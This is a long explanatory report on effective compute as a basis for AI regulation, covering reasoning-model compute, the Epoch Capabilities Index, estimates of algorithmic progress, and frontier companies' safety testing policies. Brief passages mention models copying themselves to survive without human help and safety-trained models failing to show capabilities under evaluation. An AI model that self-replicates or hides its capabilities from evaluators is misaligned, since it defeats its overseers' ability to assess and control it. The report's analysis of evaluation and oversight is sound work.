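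How long the model can think may have the largest effect. Epoch AI estimated this from two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Users can switch the newer model's "extended thinking" on and off, and the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with it on. Epoch AI concluded that the training and the thinking time contributed about equally to the total gain. The two contributions multiply, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. For the invented base model at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, effective compute after reasoning training would then be about 6 × 10^24 with thinking off and 2 × 10^25 with it on, so whether the model exceeded 10^25 would depend on that setting.

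The reference models need the same allowances as the new model. If the new model may write thousands of words before answering and the old ones must answer at once, the calculation treats the extra computation used in answering as more efficient training. Taking a majority vote over many answers from each old model would be fairer, though the reference curve would then take more computation to produce. For an initial filter, where missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a safe one, it makes sense to test the finished model with good prompts, common tools and plenty of time to think, since its users will have all three. A legal definition would then have to state the allowance, for instance as a maximum number of tokens per question, and regulators would have to revise it as people changed how they used models.

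### A basket of benchmarks

Heim and Koessler suggest avoiding the weaknesses of single tests by tying effective compute to "a nominal basket of benchmarks", which could make it the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. They do not develop the idea, but inflation is measured in a similar way. Statisticians choose a list of goods, weight each by how much households spend on it, and price the list every month. This gives one figure for the overall change, even when some prices rise and others fall.

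Somebody has to choose the tests and the weights for AI. *Capability Indexes Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes something close to the economists' basket. Each index covers one field, such as law or health care, and weights each capability by how often real work in that field requires it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures general AI capability using 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI built it on the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for their research paper, but Epoch AI owns the index.

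The method solves a problem that a fixed basket would have. No model has taken every test, because old models and new ones need tests of different difficulty. But if models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, B's two results show how much harder the second test is. A and C then become comparable although they have no test in common. Psychologists use the same idea to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues wrote it as

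score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the examples of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 on the index should score 59 per cent on the first and 72 per cent on the second.

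A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Ho, Denain and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which gives each model a range of plausible values. This version fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent of the test's range.

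The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but it works better than one might expect. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number predicted results with an average R² of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks ranked models and found an average correlation of 0.73, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models tending to beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fall short at identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models do better on the photograph task.

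The weights are a weaker point. The ECI's statistical method gives more weight to tests that carry more information about the common factor, regardless of how much they matter for work or safety. The weights also depend on how tasks are grouped into benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its tasks count about twice as much, even though the questions would be the same.

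The most serious gap for a regulator is in which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A model that was outstanding at hacking but mediocre at everything else could therefore look harmless.

Epoch AI has built a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional benchmarks, which shows that the method can work for at least one dangerous field. An earlier version, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen tests to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of those tests measured how well a model can exploit a software weakness, and few measured how well it can find one, although an attacker needs to do both. Epoch AI also rescales its field-specific indexes to rise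 at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI can show that one model is unusually good at hacking, but not that hacking ability is growing faster than other abilities across AI models as a whole.

A high rank on the ECI also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that led the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

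### From the index to compute

The index contains no information about compute. That is a strength when researchers want to study how the two are related, but it means that turning a score into effective compute is a separate step. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume a straight line:

C_m = k × log(F_m) + b

F_m is training compute, k is the capability a model gains for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b and k are fixed for a reference method, moving from one capability level to another with that method multiplies the required training compute by exp(difference in capability / k).

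Finding k requires models of different sizes that the same developer trained in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. On their original scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1-high has 2.28. The table shows how much compute that difference corresponds to under each slope, and does the same for an error of 0.1 in a score. For comparison, o3 and GPT-5 are 0.14 apart.

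| Reference family | k | GPT-4o to o1-high | Effect of an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 17 times | 1.7 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 13 times | 1.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 70 times | 2.3 times |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 21 times | 1.8 times |

So the scale converts into compute, but only very roughly. Using one Llama family instead of another changes the answer more than fivefold. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. They also warn that the line may not be straight, and that better methods may change k as well as b, in which case the gain would depend on scale. Applying slopes from Meta's models to OpenAI's is a further extrapolation.

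More data would narrow the range. Epoch AI could not estimate gains from reasoning for Google's Gemini models because it had no figures for their compute, and it had too few models from several other developers to fit a curve. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says it tests the most advanced models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. A reference curve needs those smaller models. A regulator could pay for a family of reference models and run every benchmark in the basket on each of them, which would give a slope based on consistent tests.

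A regulator would not need k if someone had trained a reference model right at the legal threshold, because it could compare another model's score on the index with the reference model's. Both scores would have to come from the same calculation. Epoch AI fits all its data together, so adding a benchmark or a model can slightly shift other models' scores, and a model close to the threshold could cross it without being changed.

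## How fast algorithms improve, and how uncertain the estimates are

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a known factor each year, a regulator could lower a compute threshold by that factor without testing any models. Published central estimates of the factor range from about 1.7 to about 60. They differ partly because of error and partly because researchers measured different things.

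### Estimates from models up to 2023

Hernandez and Brown found their 44-fold gain by re-running 15 openly available image classifiers. From 2012 to 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that easier and harder performance targets could have given rates that differed by a factor of about ten.

Erdil and Besiroglu based their own estimate on more than a hundred image classifiers. They worked out each model's training compute, which most papers did not report, from its design, dataset size and number of passes through the images. They found that better methods halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. This means the compute required fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, with an interval from 1.4 to 8.

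Using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement per year, often rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. These intervals assume that one statistical formula is correct, but Ho and colleagues tried about 90. When they pooled the ten that best predicted results left out of the fit, the central estimate changed only slightly, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

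The estimates for images and language are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation. Both studies used the same kind of statistical model, and Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both, so any fault in the approach would affect both results.

One fault is the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Developers with better methods may also have bigger budgets, in which case the analysis attributes some of the gains from their methods to compute. In Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the language-model study, relays researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He also gives a wider interval for the study, 1.5 to 64 times a year, recalculated with updated data.

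### Faster estimates since 2025

Newer estimates are higher, and they include reasoning models and some of the gains from post-training, which the earlier language study left out. Ho, Denain and colleagues used their common scale of capability to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year among the most capable models of their day. The range was 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because the relationship between capability and compute differs so much across the three Llama families. The original family gave a central estimate of 5 times a year, Llama 2 gave 4 and Llama 3.1 gave 20.

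Tracking the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, raised the central estimate to 9, with a range from 3 to 40. The most capable model isn't always the most efficient one, because a company can build it with ordinary methods and an enormous training run.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate. The post is by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and Artificial Analysis' average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, he picked out every model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through these models. At the median level, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average,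 using weights Scher chose by judgement, gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

Scher's results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold figure comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, after a very large training run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated one-tenth or so of the compute, but methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Even without Grok 3, the rate at that level was over 3,000-fold, which is also not believable. A commenter on the post blamed the whole result on Grok 3 and one Llama model. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

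The method is also biased toward models whose compute Epoch AI underestimated, because it selects the model with the lowest compute at each level. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200 because of a few such underestimates, which Scher then corrected.

Comparing two real models avoids the line-fitting. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B after training on about a tenth of the compute, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40 times a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and so uses more compute to run, which offsets part of the saving in training. Epoch AI's review compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was released five years later. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model did far better on a broad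 set of exam questions. Ho calculates a gain of only 2 to 5 times a year from this pair.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes another estimate, based on the price of reaching a fixed score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell about 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The price is for running a model, not training it, so the figure is only loosely comparable to estimates of training efficiency. Scher considers falling prices a small reason to expect a lower rate than his own results.

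After weighing this evidence, Scher estimated that algorithms improve about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50, though he says it might change for trivial reasons. Both estimates are personal judgements. Their intervals overlap a good deal, and neither man would be very surprised by a 3-fold rate.

### Catching up with the frontier and advancing it

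Scher distinguishes between two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to new levels of capability. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly, because the old model and the new one that needs less compute both exist, but they usually have to extrapolate to estimate frontier progress.

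Catching up is often easier than getting there first. Followers know that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of Google's BERT and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train, though that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation gives the leader no comparable gain. As Ho points out in the Epoch AI review, if the largest models so far took 10^25 FLOP to train, distilling them reduces the compute needed to match their capabilities but does not let a developer reach higher ones with another 10^25 FLOP.

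Frontier progress could still be the faster of the two if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns for the best models. An old method might then need vastly more compute to match a modest advance, so better methods would be equivalent to a large increase in compute.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated at the catch-up rate. If legislators chose 10^25 FLOP because of what models trained with that much compute could do, later models will have the same capabilities but fall below the threshold because they took less compute, and some of them will have learned from the larger models. The danger is the same whether the developer saved compute through a better design or by copying. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, which makes sense for studying how a training run turns compute into capability, but Scher is right to include them when predicting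 which models will fall below a threshold.

### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly factor implies that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in experiments they published in November 2025 and later revised.

They started with a small modern transformer and replaced one part at a time with an older or alternative version. They varied the activation function (a simple formula that each unit applies to its input), how the model tracks word order, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range), the learning-rate schedule, and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes). Most of the improvements were worth less than a doubling of compute. Normalisation and the optimiser helped most, and common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

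Next they built a "retro" transformer with the older versions of four parts and trained it at several sizes alongside the modern one. The two scaling curves had almost the same slope, so the newer parts saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. A separate comparison of two optimisers gave the same result.

By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute saved by the Chinchilla rule also grew with scale.

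The combined 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM applies at about 10^15 FLOP. At 10^16, they estimate that the total gain from algorithms is perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. The 3,360-fold gain they extrapolated for the notable models of 2023 is the product of three factors: 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule, and 2.6 from everything else, including a published estimate for mixture-of-experts designs.

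MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which covers the first version of this work, extends the extrapolation to 2025. At around 10^23 FLOP, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's review. The yearly gains are nearly the same, a factor of 2.1 in the revised paper and 2.2 in the review, because the larger total gain built up over a longer period.

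So over the same years, and with the same inventions, a developer with a tiny budget might have gained 20-fold and one with a leading budget thousands of times. As budgets grew, developers reached scales where the transformer's advantage was larger. A study that fits performance against time would count that growing advantage as steady invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this effect. On that view, better learning methods other than the transformer have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

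The experiments are not strong enough to settle the size of the effect. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, consider no innovations after 2023, and leave out post-training. In the Epoch AI review, Ho also objects that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which gains that depend on scale cannot easily explain. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is well supported, since another team found the same thing in models of sound, but the figure of 3,360 is much less certain.

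Even a modest dependence on scale makes it harder for a law to adjust its compute threshold for algorithmic progress. A threshold set in 2023 already reflects the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two largest historical gains, so they are no reason to lower it again. Lowering it at the old rate assumes that new inventions will bring similar gains. If those inventions come but help large training runs most, a rate measured on the largest models will overstate what a developer can do with a hundredth of the compute, and a regulator who used that rate would lower the threshold too much.

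### Better data

Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better algorithms, because both have the same effect on their measure.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data has mattered more. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages. Now they filter the text heavily, add text written by other models and choose data suited to the tasks they want models to do. Millidge also sees signs that learning methods have begun to contribute more, especially in reinforcement learning. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) describe a small experiment that separates the effect of data from that of model design. They compared GPT-2's design with OLMo-2's, and a 2019 collection of pages linked from Reddit with a carefully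 filtered collection from 2025. The newer data brought a larger gain than the newer design, but they caution against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly breaks down the savings in training Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The paper suggests that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that makes fuller use of the chips, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. Only the methods and data reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 a year. The breakdown is a guess, but a low rate for such a small model fits the finding that small training runs gain less.

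Data complicates regulation because companies keep the best of it to themselves. Competitors can soon use a published design, but they can't use a billion dollars' worth of expert-written examples that another company keeps private. An average rate of improvement may therefore not describe either the company that owns such data or its rivals.

### What the rates would do to a threshold

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today. After three years at a constant rate, the same capability would take

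10^25 / (yearly factor)^3

| Rate | Yearly factor | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.7 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| The same, rounded as usual | 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 6.3 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
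| Scher, median | 16 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The interval in Ho and colleagues' original study alone implies that the required compute could fall by a factor of anywhere from about 6 to 256 over three years. The error compounds, so the two ends of the interval are only 3.5 times apart after one year but 45 times apart after three.

These differences determine who the law would cover. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, reaching a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $260,000, and reaching one of 4.6 × 10^22 would cost about $32,000, which a university department could afford. A regulator who wants to avoid missing dangerous models has reason to assume fast progress, but at the faster rates the law would also cover small developers.

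The last row of the table is implausible, because a single A100 chip at its rated speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in less than two days, and nobody expects one chip to reproduce a leading model in that time. Scher's estimate describes two unusual years in which reasoning models arrived, and he projected it only one year ahead. Ho finds the implications of his own guess of 10 a year hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. A regulator who relied on a recent rate would have to re-estimate it often and project it only a short way ahead. The long-run rate is steadier, but it comes from models that are now at least three years old.

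### One rate for the industry, or one measurement for each model

Most of the errors described in this section affect estimates of the industry-wide rate of improvement, not measurements of one model's effective compute. To estimate the rate, researchers need the training compute of many models, which companies often keep secret. They must also separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger budgets, although the two grew together. Then they have to assume that the rate will continue.

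A direct measurement avoids these problems because it needs only the model's performance and a reference curve. For example, GPT-5 was released about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho notes in the Epoch AI review that, treated as a rate of progress, this would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year. If a regulator multiplied each model's actual compute by an industry-wide factor for its release date, Grok 4 would have about five times GPT-5's effective compute, whereas a direct measurement would give the two models about the same amount.

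A misread loss, a badly tuned reference method or a test that allows too little computation per answer can distort a direct measurement and put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Such an error has less effect on an estimate of the industry-wide rate of improvement, because errors in many models partly cancel out, unless the model is one of the few record-setting models that determine the slope of the trend.

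If developers train for the tests, estimates of the industry's rate of improvement and direct measurements of a model's effective compute both come out too high. The choice of reference method also affects both. Scale dependence distorts an industry-wide rate whenever a regulator applies it to models of a different size from those in the study. It distorts a direct measurement only if the regulator extrapolates the reference curve or uses a single factor to convert between reference methods.

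## How AI companies have used effective compute in their safety policies

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test a model, and the test results then determined the safeguards. This use is less demanding than a legal threshold, because a rough figure is good enough as long as it does not make the tests come too late. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin to prevent late testing.

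### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) built its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level before the company had prepared the safeguards for it.

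To keep that promise, Anthropic had to detect that a model was approaching dangerous capabilities before it reached them. The policy therefore required Anthropic to test for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months. Anthropic planned to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still below the level of concern, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

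Anthropic defined a model's effective compute as roughly the amount of computation its training would have needed without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. The company would measure it by tracking how capabilities scaled, for instance using loss on a test set. This measurement did not quite match the definition, which included gains from fine-tuning that loss largely doesn't reflect. The three-month rule, whose stated purpose was to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools, made up for this.

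If a model set off an alarm and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If the measures were not ready, it would pause training and find out whether the alarm had been too sensitive. If so, it could design new tests and amend the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to its parameters, and senior managers would consider deleting them.

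### A margin of 1.5

Suppose the alarm goes off at an effective compute of A, so the level of concern is 6A. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below A and finds nothing. The next test comes after a fourfold rise, at almost 4A, which leaves a margin of

6A / 4A = 1.5

Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might call for tests at every doubling, which would raise the margin to 3.

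Anthropic wanted the margin so that it could keep training while staff ran the tests. At a constant pace, a run takes about half as long to get from 4A to 6A as it took to reach 4A, so a run that reached 4A after six weeks would reach the level of concern about three weeks later. A later version of the policy allowed about a month for a full round of tests.

A small measurement error could also use up the margin. In the invented example from earlier, a model with a loss 0.283 above the floor has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose this is the level of concern, 6A. If the company measures that difference as 0.301, an error of less than 1 per cent of the model's total loss, it calculates an effective compute of about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4A. The company would think it was on time for a scheduled test when the model had already reached the level of concern.

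Models also improve after training, as people find better ways to fine-tune and prompt them. Anthropic later guessed that such improvements were worth a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.3 in three months. That would reduce the margin from 1.5 to 1.1, before accounting for any measurement error.

The sixfold buffer was also only a target. To confirm that a test gives warning at one-sixth of the effective compute that makes a model dangerous, a company would have to know that amount, and nobody had yet built such a model. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that by October 2024 its tests in one field had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions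 might become necessary later.

Incomplete testing is a bigger threat to the buffer. According to the same log, some of the tests left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have missed much. But the ninefold gain that Davidson and colleagues estimated for step-by-step prompting on school mathematics is larger than the whole buffer, and nobody knows what the gain was on Anthropic's tests.

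### Intervals at other companies

OpenAI chose a shorter interval in its draft framework of December 2023. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's pledge to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous capabilities, then test it with and without its safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set the interval at a sixfold increase in effective compute.

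For a sixteenfold rise in effective compute, OpenAI's rule called for four rounds of tests, Anthropic's for two and Google DeepMind's for one. Testing only after each sixfold increase would leave no margin if the buffer were also sixfold, so a company that tests this infrequently needs warnings that trigger earlier.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, also used a factor of six, but applied it to performance, a vaguer measure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes Naver's aim to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It is unclear what a sixfold increase means, because a model that scores 48 per cent on a test cannot improve its score sixfold, and loss cannot fall sixfold if most of it is irreducible. Naver added that the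 amount of computing can serve as an indicator, since performance usually rises with size. This suggests that Naver had in mind something close to raw training compute, which would not capture gains from better methods.

### From a schedule to a filter

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024. In the version of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective compute decided whether a model needed a full assessment at all. Anthropic first compared the model with the last one it had fully assessed. If the new model was not "notably more capable", no further testing was necessary, although the executive in charge of the policy could order it anyway. A model counted as notably more capable if either

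- it did notably better on automated tests in fields relevant to the risks, which Anthropic defined as a rise of 4x or more in effective compute, or
- six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small upgrades counted cumulatively. Three upgrades of 1.9x each would bring a model to 1.9, then 3.6, then 6.9 times the effective compute of the assessed model, and the third would trigger a new assessment.

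A footnote gave a more careful definition than the 2023 one. A K-fold rise in effective compute meant that a pre-trained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, which shifted the performance measure from general loss towards the abilities that worried the company. It called the choice of method an open research question and warned that it might replace effective compute with another metric "in a similar spirit".

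Because the footnote referred to pre-trained models, the 4x rule still missed most gains from post-training. Anthropic used the six-month rule because it had no metric for those gains. The policy's estimates suggest that the six-month rule would often have applied first. Anthropic put the yearly growth in training compute at 4.2x and the gain from better algorithms at 2.8x, which together increase effective compute about 12x a year. A company advancing at that average pace would take nearly seven months to quadruple its effective compute, but one with an unusually large new model would reach 4x sooner.

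The policy also used effective compute to limit training. If Anthropic could not yet protect a model well enough against theft, it would not train another with comparable or greater capabilities, which it defined as having at least as much effective compute as the first. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the company could cap further training at less than the usual 4x until the stronger safeguards were ready.

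Anthropic defined one danger threshold as a rate of growth in effective compute. It would conclude that AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically if the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose, or seemed set to rise, by about 1,000x in a year. To get this number, Anthropic multiplied the yearly growth in training compute (4.2x) and algorithmic efficiency (2.8x) by an informal estimate of 3x for post-training, which gave about 35x a year. It then squared the result to represent two years of progress in one. Squaring magnifies any error in the yearly rate. If post-training were worth 2x a year instead of 3x, the yearly rate would be about 24x and the threshold only about 550x.

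Anthropic said it relaxed the schedule because testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. Its latest round had also finished three days late because staff had taken extra time to bring out the model's abilities. As for the 6x buffer, the company said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict a precise one. Instead, it would make informal forecasts and argue case by case that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold even with foreseeable improvements.

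The omitted prompting techniques support the case for fewer and better tests, since a hurried test can miss more capability than a few months of progress would add. But at Anthropic's own guess of 3x a year, post-training improvements over the longer interval of six months would multiply effective compute by about 1.7, which would have exceeded the old margin of 1.5 without any further pre-training.

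### What replaced the multiples

By the end of 2025, effective compute had largely disappeared from the policies of companies other than Anthropic. Of the rules on timing that METR quotes in its December 2025 edition, only Anthropic's uses the term.

| Company | When it tests or assesses a model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not cover |
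| Google DeepMind | At the first external release of a new frontier model, then after meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| Microsoft | During and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Amazon | During training, before deployment, and before major updates |
| Magic, a coding company | Once a model passes 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark |
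| G42, an Emirati company | Throughout, starting with a comparison against other companies' models |

OpenAI introduced its new wording in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI uses the legal compute thresholds in a separate document for models under the EU's AI Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it notes that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

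Among the rules that don't measure compute, G42's is the most similar to effective compute. G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. This comparison needs no scaling curve, and outsiders can repeat it if they have access to both models. A company can't use the rule if its model scores higher than everyone else's.

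Anthropic dropped its effective-compute multiple in 2026. The third version of its policy took effect in February, and the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), mentions effective compute only in its list of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, though the policy gives no number for "significantly".

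Anthropic's threshold for automated research still partly reflects the idea of effective compute. It no longer includes the 1,000x figure, but it involves a doubling of the rate of AI progress. A footnote gives a hypothetical example: if compute grows 3x in a year and algorithms become 3x more efficient, the "effective scaleup" is 9x, and a year at double the rate would bring roughly 81x. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

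In the July text, Anthropic gives no specific reason for abandoning effective compute, but it does explain the wider rewrite. It had found lists of controls for future levels of capability too rigid, and it said it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Its main argument was that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections.

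That argument probably made an exact trigger less important. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first policy committed Anthropic to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for the next level. The alarm, the interval and the buffer were meant to make the pause come in time. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it says it may pause in others.

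The growth of reasoning training is another likely cause across the industry. A multiple based on pre-training would not have shown OpenAI how much o1 had improved on GPT-4o. OpenAI's second framework names o1 and o3 as examples of models it covers. A trigger based on capability or a planned release covers such models however the developer improved them.

### Why the measure suits a company

Effective compute is much easier for a developer to use than for anyone outside the company. The developer already has scaling curves for its own methods, because it uses them to plan large training runs. It also saves checkpoints during training and can measure each one's loss on private text, which reduces the risk that the model has already trained on it.

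The company also needs only the ratio between a model's effective compute and that of the last model it assessed. It can apply a 4x rule without knowing whether the new model's effective compute is 10^25 or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On the invented curve, a fourfold rise in effective compute lowers the loss above the floor by 19 per cent. If that loss was 0.283 for the assessed model, the company can calculate in advance that the next assessment is due when a checkpoint reaches about 0.230. Because the earlier model anchors the curve, the company extrapolates by a factor of four instead of a thousand.

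A company can also change its reference method between model generations. Nobody has to compare its figures with a rival's, or with its own from five years earlier, so a new baseline causes little trouble. A law that applied one threshold to every developer for years would require both comparisons, which would make the method harder to change.

Finally, the developer can test a version of the model without safety training, which outsiders rarely see. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests could fail an evaluation of a capability it had. Its second policy called for testing models without this training, but with basic fine-tuning to make them follow instructions and use tools.

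### What outsiders can check

The same private curves and data make the result hard for anyone else to check. METR describes outside scrutiny as the way for independent experts to validate a company's safety claims. To check a claim that a new model was only 3x above the last in effective compute, those experts would need the baseline model's scores, the slope of the company's scaling curve, the datasets and their weights. Anthropic's policy did not commit the company to publishing any of these.

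The problem was worst for models that fell below 4x. A full assessment produced a written report for the chief executive, and Anthropic promised to publish a summary when it released the model. Models below 4x needed no full assessment, and so no report. If an error understated a model's improvement and put it below 4x, Anthropic would not have had to run the tests that might have revealed the error.

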